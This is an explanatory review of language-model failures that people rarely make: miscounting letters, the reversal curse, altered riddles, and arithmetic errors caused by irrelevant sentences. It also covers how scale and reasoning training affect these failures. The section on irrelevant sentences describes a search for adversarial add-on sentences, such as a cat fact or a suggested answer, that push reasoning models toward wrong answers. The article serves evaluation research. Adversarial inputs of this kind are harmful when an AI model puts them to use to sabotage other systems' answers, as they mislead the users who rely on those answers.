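# Which inhuman failures of language models persist with scale and reasoning training

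## What counts as an inhuman failure, and what scale and reasoning training change

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models make some mistakes that people rarely make, and only some of these mistakes have become less common. Leading models used to miscount the letters in common words, such as the r's in "strawberry", but current ones mostly get such questions right. A model that has learned from its training text that A is B still often fails to recall that B is A when asked about B, a failure called the *reversal curse*. Other mistakes that people rarely make include getting an arithmetic problem wrong because someone added an irrelevant sentence, giving the famous answer to a riddle whose wording has changed, and breaking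 a rule because the request ends in a string of gibberish.

### The comparison with people

An error counts as inhuman if models often make it on items where people rarely do. It also counts if people and models err in opposite directions on the same items.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found that language models did better on genuine riddles than on altered ones, while people did the opposite. They took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each so that a literal reading gives the answer. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly, while 100 people answered 50.5% and 80.5%. The overall scores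 don't show this difference, because they were nearly equal, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for the people.

Many model errors are not inhuman failures, because people make them too. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), separates errors that people typically avoid from errors that reproduce human biases. Anchoring belongs to the second group, since an early piece of information pulls later judgments towards it in both models and people.

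Calling a failure "inhuman" requires a human baseline, meaning a measured score for people on the same items, because intuition is a poor guide to which errors people avoid. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on short everyday scenarios. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The answer is colder, since the soup isn't on the stove, but people frequently got this wrong. Their accuracy over the whole test was 71%, against 90% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second group of participants tended to repeat their errors when given the same question again, and some defended them, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. If the researchers had tested only models, wrong answers to the soup question would have looked like a machine's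 lack of common sense.

Most tests of language models lack a human baseline. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that only 32.4% of the articles introducing them compared the results with one. The omission is harmless when a task is clearly easy for people. *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on letters within words, calls questions like the one about "strawberry" "trivially solvable by humans". It is less obvious that people would find the same questions trivial for a random string of forty letters.

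People and models also need to be tested under similar conditions. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to give people the exact items and wording that the models get, and to report which people they tested. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while the model gets the question with no preparation. This objection applies to the riddle study. Its participants wrote on paper with no time limit, while the models had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and all ran without their extended-reasoning mode. The 50.7% is therefore a fair figure for quick answers, but it is little evidence of how the same models perform when they can work through the problem first.

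A bad score also doesn't prove that an ability is missing. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who knows the material but fails the exam because of anxiety. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability *competence* and its expression on a given occasion *performance*. Calling a failure inhuman describes only performance.

### Tokens, weights and chains of thought

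Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are often whole words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model's output is also made of tokens. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual way of choosing the tokens, an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours until it has a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. "Strawberry" may reach the model as three numbers, standing for "str", "aw" and "berry", and these numbers do not show how the word is spelled.

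The basic training task is *next-token prediction*. The model works through trillions of tokens of text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty at that position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. Training reduces these penalties by adjusting the model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Truth and sound reasoning lower the penalty only where they help to predict the text. *Scale* means the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used in this basic training.

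A language model can answer from the text it is given (the prompt) or from what it learned in training. If a user pastes in the first chapter of a novel and asks who owns the dog, the answer is *in context*, meaning that it appears in the prompt. If the user asks for the capital of Mongolia and supplies nothing else, the model has to use what training stored *in the weights*. A model can be reliable with one source and unreliable with the other. The reversal curse, for instance, concerns facts in the weights. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) defines it as a failure to retrieve a fact in the reverse of the order given in the training text.

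A model produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers. Barolo explains that early models often failed at hard maths problems because they answered immediately, in one or two tokens, and had to fit all the work into those few passes. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Each token of reasoning adds another pass, and later passes can use the earlier steps because they stay in context. Researchers first got models to reason this way by putting worked examples in the prompt.

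*Reasoning training* makes writing a chain of thought a habit. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer, usually in mathematics or programming, and writes several chains of thought. A program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make chains like the successful ones more probable. This cycle repeats over a great many problems. A *reasoning model* is one that has had this training and writes a chain of thought by default or on request. Because the reward depends on the final answer, the method works most directly on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers have to measure its effect on other kinds of question.

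### Five ways to lose a failure

Suppose an older model makes some error and a newer one doesn't. There are at least five possible reasons.

A newer model may avoid an older model's failure because of scale, meaning that it is larger or was trained on more text. It may write a chain of thought where the older model answered at once, which doesn't change the weights. It may have had reasoning training, which does change the weights and could help even when the model answers directly. Its developer may have added examples made to remove that one failure, which is *targeted training*. Or the model may use an outside tool. One line of code can count the r's in any word, so a model that can run code only has to recognise when to do so.

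Separating the effects of scale and written reasoning requires changing one while holding everything else fixed. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on handling characters, includes a comparison for each. For scale, it compares three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of openly available models, all without a chain of thought. Accuracy at giving the length of a string rose from 69.8% with 2 billion weights to 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. For written reasoning, it compares a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, with its thinking mode off and on. Turning thinking on lowered the model's score at judging whether a string is a palindrome from 95.2% to 88.6%.

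The second comparison does not test reasoning training, because both runs use the same weights. It also requires that the switch actually turn reasoning off. Larni and colleagues note that for DeepSeek-R1-32B, one of the models they used, the "non-thinking" setting stops the software from recording the chain of thought separately but does not stop the model from reasoning.

Many published comparisons are less clean than this. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. It includes a good comparison, Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, but it also compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with OpenAI's o3, which is harder to interpret. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, while o3 has had reasoning training and writes a chain of thought before it answers. If o3 does better on some item, the cause might be the training.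 It might also be the extra tokens, in which case GPT-4o might have done as well if told to work step by step, or some other difference between the two products, about which OpenAI has published little. Separating the effects of training and extra tokens takes four runs: a model before reasoning training and the same model after it, each with and without a chain of thought. The distinction matters in practice because a user who turns thinking off to save money keeps only whatever benefit came from the training. A study that doesn't separate the two effects can't be used to predict how well the model will work for that user.

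Targeted training is the hardest to rule out, since companies seldom publish their training data and a widely mocked failure is an obvious one to fix. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models in November 2025 answered the plain "strawberry" question correctly but failed on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. A correct answer to the famous version is therefore weak evidence that a model has overcome the general failure.

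### Faded, reduced and persistent

A failure has *faded* if current models err about as rarely as people do on ordinary items. It is *reduced* if current models err less often than earlier ones but still have trouble with the same items. It is *persistent* if neither scale nor reasoning training reliably lowers the error rate.

The same failure can earn two of these labels at once, depending on the items. Take an invented test with easy and hard versions of one task, and suppose that the error rates come out like this:

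| | People | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Hard items | 3% | 80% | 24% |

The failure has faded on the easy items. On the hard ones, the newer model errs less than a third as often as the older one, but still eight times as often as people. If its remaining errors fall on the same sort of hard item as before, the failure there is reduced. The model's overall error rate depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard items. On a benchmark of 900 easy items and 100 hard ones, the newer model makes 9 + 24 = 33 errors in 1,000, or 3.3%, and a research group may well announce that the problem is solved. On one with 100 easy items and 900 hard ones, the same model makes 1 + 216 = 217 errors, or 21.7%, and another group may well announce that the problem is not solved.

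*SyntaxBench* shows something like this in real data. On four of its six tasks, most of the models with 27 billion weights or more reached at least 90%. On the hardest task, which asks for the text between two numbered character positions in a document of several hundred words, the best score was 6.75%. It is unclear whether this counts as an inhuman failure, because Larni and colleagues compare models only with one another, and a person asked to find character 1,204 on a printed page by eye would probably lose count too.

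The definition of a persistent failure covers only scale and reasoning training, so other changes, such as changes to the training text, may still fix one. For example, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on a fact in both orders largely removes the reversal curse.

### What the same models can do

Simple errors are surprising in the models of late 2026 because those models are very capable. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.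 A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

Progress in software has been just as quick. The evaluation group METR rates models by their *time horizon*, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete with a given reliability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability, compared with about five for the version released two and a half months earlier. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours), partly because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*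 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that measurement was getting harder still.

It seems odd that models that can prove theorems can also fail a riddle about a cowboy who leaves on Monday. This is partly because the two tasks are judged differently. A proof checker rejects every faulty step, so a model can fail a thousand times and researchers publish only the proof that passes, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a riddle judges it by its first answer.

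## Counting letters in a word

In 2024, a leading chatbot often answered "two" when people asked how many r's there are in "strawberry". A child can find the right answer, three, by counting the letters. Current models mostly answer correctly, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from scale, written reasoning or training on the question itself.

### From tokens back to letters

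GPT-4's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives each piece as a number that doesn't encode its spelling. To answer immediately, it must have learned in training that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, and it must add these counts in a single pass through its layers.

The tokens that make up a word also vary with its capitalization and the characters around it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* lists sixteen ways "strawberry" can appear in text, such as with a capital letter or after a bracket, and GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens to cover them. The same vocabulary has 11 tokens for "apple". The model has to learn the spelling of each token separately.

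Spelling the word out gets around this. A letter standing alone is normally its own token, so once the model has written "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", it has ten separate items in context. It can then write a running count of the r's, which reaches 1 at the third letter, 2 at the eighth and 3 at the ninth. Both steps are easier than the original problem. The model has to recall a spelling, which language models do fairly well, and then count along a list.

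Spelling out the word doesn't help if the model skips the second step, counting the letters. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives an example in which a conventional model, instructed to work step by step, correctly spelled S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, wrote that there was one R, and then answered two.

The size of the problem in ordinary chat models is clearest from Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* They took 7,790 English words, spread evenly by length, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the number of r's in each. It got 1,188 of them wrong, or 15.25%. (Counting r's is error-prone for people too: the paper gives the pieces of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", which have four r's between them.)

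They then trained copies of GPT-4o on the correct counts of a single letter, using a different set of words, and tested each copy on three letters. These are the error rates:

| | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

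Targeted training therefore works, even on words that were not in the training set. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains. That can't fully explain the improvement, because training on r also removed most of the errors on m, a letter whose counts the model had never been given. Some more general skill must have carried over to m, but it didn't carry over to a, and it is unclear why.

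### Why spelling takes so long to learn

People seldom write down how a word is spelled, because anyone reading it can see. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Strawberry Problem* that next-token prediction therefore gives a model few occasions to learn spelling, as with common-sense facts that nobody bothers to state.

They also put the argument in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. If *X* is the text around a word and *C* is the word's letters, their mutual information is the average of log[*p*(*x*, *c*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*c*))], which they take to be close to zero. As stated, this can't be right, because a word and its spelling determine each other. Any text that helps to predict the word helps exactly as much to predict its letters, and language models are good at predicting words from the surrounding text. The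 informal version of the argument still holds, since ordinary text rarely connects a token with the separate letters inside it.

Cosma and colleagues watched the learning happen by training small models from scratch on 19 artificial tasks, such as deleting every r from a sentence or reversing its words. Twelve of the tasks required handling letters, though none required counting them. Each "word" was a random string of four, six or eight letters, encoded as a single token. For much of the training the models got almost nothing right on the letter tasks, and then their accuracy rose suddenly.

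Larger models reached the turning point sooner. With a vocabulary of 8,192 four-letter words, a model with 10 million weights had not reached it after 750,000 training steps. A model with 45 million weights reached it after 180,000 steps, and one with 150 million reached it after 81,000.

Larger vocabularies delayed the sudden improvement. The proposed explanation comes from percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join up into one connected network. Here the points are tokens and letters, and a link forms when the model learns that a token contains a letter. The sudden improvement comes when enough of the points are connected. The theory predicts that the number of steps needed grows with √(*V* × *K*), where *V* is the number of tokens and *K* is the number of letters in each, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the number of steps by √2, or about 1.41. When the vocabulary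 went from 8,192 to 16,384, the number of steps grew by a factor of 1.44 in the 45-million-weight model and 1.36 in the 150-million-weight one, both close to the prediction.

Developers have made models larger, which speeds up the learning of spelling, but they have also enlarged the vocabularies, which slows it down. Google's Gemma 3, for example, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The experiments don't show where a commercial model is on this curve, because commercial models are thousands of times larger and train on real text.

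### Hidden letters or bad counting

Tokens clearly make letters harder to get at. Researchers disagree about whether that is what causes the counting errors.

The best recent evidence that it does comes from SyntaxBench, a set of tests by Larni and colleagues. They tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on English words and on random strings of the same lengths. Their counting task asks for the length of the whole string, whereas the familiar "strawberry" question asks how many times the letter "r" appears. A model could work out the length of "strawberry" by knowing that "str", "aw" and "berry" have three, two and five letters, without knowing which letters they contain.

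In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on this task rises with size, but splitting the results by type of string shows something odder:

| Qwen3.5 model | English words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 75.5% | 64.0% |
| 9 billion weights | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| 27 billion weights | 91.5% | 100.0% |

The two larger models counted letters better in random strings than in English words, and only the smallest model did better on words. The larger models probably did better on random strings because the tokenizer has few entries that match random letters and so cuts them into smaller pieces. Random strings averaged 1.9 characters per token and English words 3.2. Because the strings and words were matched in length, this is good evidence that larger tokens make counting harder.

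Larni and colleagues also report that accuracy on English words falls as the words take up more tokens. Without reasoning, it drops from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it drops from 100% to 75%. They attribute this to the tokenizer too, but the evidence here is much weaker. The 97.7% figure is based on only 44 words, 43 of them correct. Letters are also most hidden when a word is a single token, so one-token words should be the hardest if hidden letters were the main problem. Words of six or more tokens are mostly long and rare, and length alone could account for a good part of the drop.

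*CharBench* suggests that tokenization is not the main cause of miscounting. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on strings of 4 to 10 characters, with instructions to reply with only a number. When asked how often a letter occurs, the models averaged 77.3% accuracy and GPT-4o got 89.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (0.009) or the average number of letters per token (−0.083). It had a stronger correlation with the true count (−0.340), meaning that GPT-4o made more errors when the letter occurred more times, but the count accounts for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

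The *CharBench* result probably doesn't rule out the tokenizer as a cause. A model that didn't know how many r's a word contains and always answered "one" would be right whenever the true count was one and wrong whenever it was three, so its errors would follow the true count exactly even though it never counted. Some small models behave much like this. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* found that small Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly gave one fixed number, typically 1, and that their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. *CharBench* also reports that models tended to undercount. Its result fits a model that doesn't know the letters and falls back on a small number just as well as it fits one that can't keep a tally.

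Tokenization is more clearly linked to errors about a letter's position than to errors in counting. On the *CharBench* task of finding where a letter first occurs in a word, average accuracy was only 43.6%, and GPT-4o tended to do worse when the token containing the letter was longer. That correlation (−0.245) was the strongest measured for GPT-4o on this task.

Large models have mostly learned which letters a word contains, but counting and locating those letters is harder for them. When Larni and colleagues asked whether a given letter occurs in an English word, every model with at least 27 billion weights was right more than 96% of the time, with or without reasoning.

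### Models that receive the letters

Both of these studies compare different words within models that all use tokens. A better test of the cause is to change the model.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* trains pairs of models on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer. The only difference is that one model in each pair also has information about a token's spelling in the list of numbers that represents the token. In the largest pair, with a little under a billion weights each, this raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Models therefore miscount letters partly because tokens hide the spelling. But the model with spelling information still got nearly three in four counting questions wrong, and neither model could reverse a single word. These were small models with little training,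 so the low scores mean less than the difference between them.

In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) also treat tokenization as a key factor. To address it, they vary how the tokenizer splits the same text during training, so that the model sees a word broken into pieces in several ways. Models trained this way learned details of spelling that the usual fixed split obscures.

A more drastic change is to have the model read bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. An English letter takes up one byte. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray et al., 2025) compared three earlier byte-level models with Olmo 3, an ordinary token-based model of similar size, on two sets of tests about the characters in words. The byte-level models scored between 47.3% and 49.3%, and Olmo 3 scored 56.0%. The comparison isn't fair, because Olmo 3 had probably trained on far more text,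 but it does show that access to every letter is not enough to make a model excellent at spelling.

Their own experiment is more informative. They converted Olmo 3 into a byte-level model, Bolmo, and continued its training on a mixture of text in which about 0.04% was spelling exercises, such as reversing a word or swapping two of its letters. They also gave the original Olmo 3 the same amount of further training on the same mixture, without changing its tokens. Bolmo scored 75.1% and the further-trained Olmo 3 scored 71.0%, compared with 56.0% for the original Olmo 3. Further training without any change to the tokens therefore produced 15.0 of the 19.1 points that separate Bolmo from the original.

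However, Bolmo still uses token-like units. It gathers its bytes into groups that largely follow the old token boundaries, and it does most of its computation on those groups. A purer byte-level model might gain more. Still, the result fits well with the argument of Cosma and colleagues. Tokens make spelling hard to learn from ordinary text, and a tiny amount of text that spells things out makes up for most of the loss.

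### The famous word and its variants

Developers thus had an easy fix available, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* suggests that they applied it to the famous strawberry question. Its evidence is two sets of screenshots. The first, from November 16, 2025, shows versions of ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failing on variants of the question, including misspellings and a made-up word. The second, from January 7, 2026, is meant to show that recent models had been trained explicitly on the original question.

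This is suggestive, but it isn't strong evidence. The paper says that the failures are a selection from a few attempts to trip the models up, so they give no error rate. A model can also learn the answer to a famous question without anyone deciding to teach it. People have discussed the r's in "strawberry" online since 2024, usually giving the right answer, and a model trained on those discussions can learn "three" as it learns any other fact. Deliberate patching and ordinary training on web text would both produce a model that is right about "strawberry" but unreliable on other words.

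The misspelled variants are also an imperfect test, because a model may treat the extra r in "strawberrry" as a typo and answer about the real word. Cosma and colleagues mention earlier research in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on a similar task because they corrected misspellings that they should have left alone. Human proofreaders miss doubled letters too. The made-up word is a better test because neither a memorised answer nor a corrected spelling will help with it.

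Whatever the cause, asking how many r's are in "strawberry" is no longer a useful test. Running a current model on the 7,790 words that Conde and colleagues used, and comparing its results for "strawberry" with those for other ten-letter words, would provide far better evidence than screenshots.

### What written reasoning changes, and what it costs

Written reasoning should help with counting letters more than with most tasks, because a model can write the letters out one at a time. It sometimes did help in tests by Larni and colleagues. With thinking off, Qwen3.6-27B gave the right length for 96.5% of English words and 99.5% of random strings, and with thinking on, it got all 400 right. Gemma4-31B scored the same in both modes.

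Thinking can also lower accuracy, as it did when Qwen3.6-27B had to recognise palindromes, but the effect depended on the prompt. With no worked examples in the prompt, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, it lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and the loss came from real palindromes that the model rejected. Larni and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought interferes with tasks that a model can already do. That doesn't explain why thinking helped when there were no examples, so the cause may have more to do with how the model uses examples.

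The benefits of reasoning are much larger on harder tasks. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on practical tasks that depend on single characters, such as reading a map drawn in text or working out what someone typed from a log of keystrokes, including backspaces. On the keystroke task, the chat models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 both scored 0%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 scored 94% and 100%. Hou and colleagues found that the reasoning models broke tokens into characters in their chains of thought, much as one would to count the letters in "strawberry".

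These pairs of models differ in both their training and how much they write, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. Comparing OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort is cleaner. When asked to spot diagonal lines of five stones on a Gomoku board, it scored 42% at low effort and 97% at high effort. Reasoning training alone was evidently not enough, and the model also needed to write more.

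The extra reasoning uses many more tokens. The average response on the Gomoku task grew from about 2,100 tokens to about 13,000. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-V3 used 21 tokens on average and DeepSeek-R1 used 2,102.

Small models often got nothing for the extra expense. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs did worse on most of the tasks than the plain version. In a separate experiment, Hou and colleagues controlled how long this small reasoning model thought about a task with DNA and protein sequences, cutting it off if it ran over and inserting "Wait" if it tried to stop early. Its performance peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then fell. (Forcing a model to go on after it has finished is a rather artificial way to make it think longer, so the decline may not carry over to normal use.)

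Even the large reasoning models make mistakes when they have to handle many letters. On a set of Morse and Caesar ciphers, GPT-5 got 40% of the answers exactly right. But its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones, so it typically got a few characters wrong in a long string.

These studies suggest that the failure has faded on ordinary words for large models that write out their reasoning. It is reduced but still present when models answer immediately, and long words and repeated letters still cause errors. These findings are tentative because GPT-5 is the newest large model with reported error rates, and its tasks differed slightly from the strawberry question. The studies also did not test people on the same items. People would surely do well on "strawberry", but they might miscount the 13 letters in "osphresiology", one of the words that Gemma4-31B got wrong.

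Models have barely improved at finding text by its character position in a long document. In tests by Larni and colleagues, no model reached 7% with four worked examples, and Qwen3.5 scored 0.5% with both 9 and 27 billion weights. Spelling out the text is a poor remedy because the English documents averaged 2,128 characters and numbering each character takes at least two tokens. A model would have to write more than 4,000 tokens without a mistake to reach the end of an average document.

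A program can do the same job instantly if the model writes it correctly. Small models from 2024 often made mistakes in the code. When *StringLLM* had them write code to answer questions about random strings, Llama-3.1-8B was right only 21.8% of the time. Training on such tasks raised its accuracy to 66.9% and hardly changed its general abilities. Such code is usually only a line or two long, and current large models should have little trouble writing it. Larni and colleagues recommend leaving character positions to ordinary software.

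## Being misled by irrelevant sentences in a problem

An irrelevant detail in an arithmetic problem can make a language model get the answer wrong. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of those are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave this problem to OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B in *GSM-Symbolic*. Both models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

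Newer models mostly ignore irrelevant sentences in ordinary school problems. Some still make mistakes when the added text looks like mathematics, and reasoning for longer can make this worse.

### Early tests

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, and wrote many versions of each, with one irrelevant sentence added. One problem asks how much Maria spends on soap in a year if an $8 bar lasts her two months. The answer is $48. One version added a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. Given that version, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 answered $96 when it wrote an ordinary chain of thought and $960 when it first split the problem into smaller questions.

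With a chain of thought, this model got 5.0% of the original problems wrong and 27.6% of the altered ones. Part of the increase may come from selection, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved in the original wording. Any change in wording was therefore likely to add some errors. But selection can't explain why the error rate depended so much on the topic of the added sentence. The model got 36.9% of problems wrong when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and 19.3% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size.

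Shi and colleagues also report that the model solved only 6% of the problems with every added sentence they tried. This result is less bad than it sounds because they tested about 40 versions of each problem. A model that got 93% of versions right, with its errors scattered at random, would solve only about 6% of problems in all 40.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used remarks that seem relevant, like the one about small kiwis. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and then added a remark that changes nothing. Every model saw eight worked examples and wrote out its reasoning. These are some of the error rates:

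| | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 36.9% |
| o1-mini | 5.5% | 34.0% |
| o1-preview | 7.3% | 22.6% |

Both o1 models had reasoning training, and GPT-4o did not. On the altered problems, o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o but o1-mini did only slightly better, so reasoning training did not reliably fix this failure in 2024. Errors fell slowly with scale. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the error rate on the altered problems fell from 84.3% with 2 billion weights to 77.7% with 9 billion and 70.0% with 27 billion.

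Some of the altered problems are less clear than the one about kiwis. In one, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3. The question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins if the buyers plan to give away three loaves and two muffins. The official answer is $60, because donating food doesn't change what it cost. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong on a literal reading, but the word "if" makes the donation seem relevant, and plenty of people might read the question that way.

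Ambiguity doesn't explain all such errors. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) inserted only numbers whose units differed from those in the original problem, so adding or subtracting them would make no sense. In one problem, a drawer that is 80 percent full holds 11 rulers and 34 crayons, Tim adds 14 larger rulers, and the drawer becomes 95 percent full. The model has to work out how many rulers are now in the drawer. The extra numbers raised the error rate of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 6.3% to 21.4%, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet from 10.0% to 30.6%.

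### The sentence about cats

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead a reasoning model on any maths problem. They had GPT-4o rewrite each problem up to 20 times, stopping if DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, got it wrong. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of the rewritten problems also fooled the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers checked those by hand, only about 60% still meant the same as the original.

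The three additions chosen from the rest could follow any problem, and they are readable English, unlike the meaningless strings that some other searches produce. One is advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, one is the "interesting fact" that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one is a question such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

Rajeev and colleagues added each of these to 225 problems. They compared the results with how often a model got the unaltered problems wrong through random variation, which was 1.5% of the time for R1. They report the increases as multiples, which work out to roughly these error rates:

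| Addition | DeepSeek-R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Advice about saving | 2.6% (1.7 times) | 5.5% (1.94 times) |
| Fact about cats | 1.5% (1.0 times) | 3.5% (1.24 times) |
| Question suggesting a number | 3.0% (2.0 times) | 3.5% (1.24 times) |
| Any of the three | 4.5% (3.0 times) | 8.0% (2.83 times) |

The cat sentence had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

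The tripled error rate in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks. It counts a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If each attempt had a 1.5% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the model would fail at least one of the three attempts on 4.4% of problems, even if the additions did nothing. Errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so chance probably explains somewhat less than this. The separate results for the advice and the suggested number are better evidence of a real effect, but the effect is small. For R1, the suggested number made a difference of three or four problems in 225.

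The irrelevant sentences also made the models write more. R1's response was more than twice its original length in 16.2% of cases, and o1's in 9.9%, though response length also varies from run to run without any additions. A user who pays by the token may notice the longer responses before the extra errors.

### Thinking longer about a cat and a dog

Rajeev and colleagues used competition problems as well as school ones, while Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked questions that a small child could answer. A typical prompt begins "You have a cat and a dog" and ends by asking how many animals you have. The answer is always 2, but the prompt includes one to five distracting statements before the question, such as a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams.

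With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. Gema and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they gave the model a budget of reasoning tokens and told it to use them all. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer, and the other Claude models' accuracy fell too. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect, while the open models Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B did better with some reasoning than with none.

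In the second, the researchers did not set how long the model reasoned. They collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and about 30% of its longest.

R1's decline is the most dramatic result, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the errors. A model may write more when it is confused, so its longest responses would contain the most errors even if length did no harm. The budget experiment is better evidence because the researchers set the length, and R1 showed no clear trend there. For Claude Opus 4, extra reasoning probably did cause errors. Ordering a model to use every token is artificial, but the Claude models still got worse when told they needn't use the whole budget.

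The chains of thought suggest what went wrong. A model would start with the irrelevant details, consider the simple answer, and then return to the details. Gema and colleagues found that the models tried to use all the information in the prompt, and that longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to do so. They also found that models tried complicated solutions when a question resembled a famous puzzle, a failure closer to the one on altered riddles.

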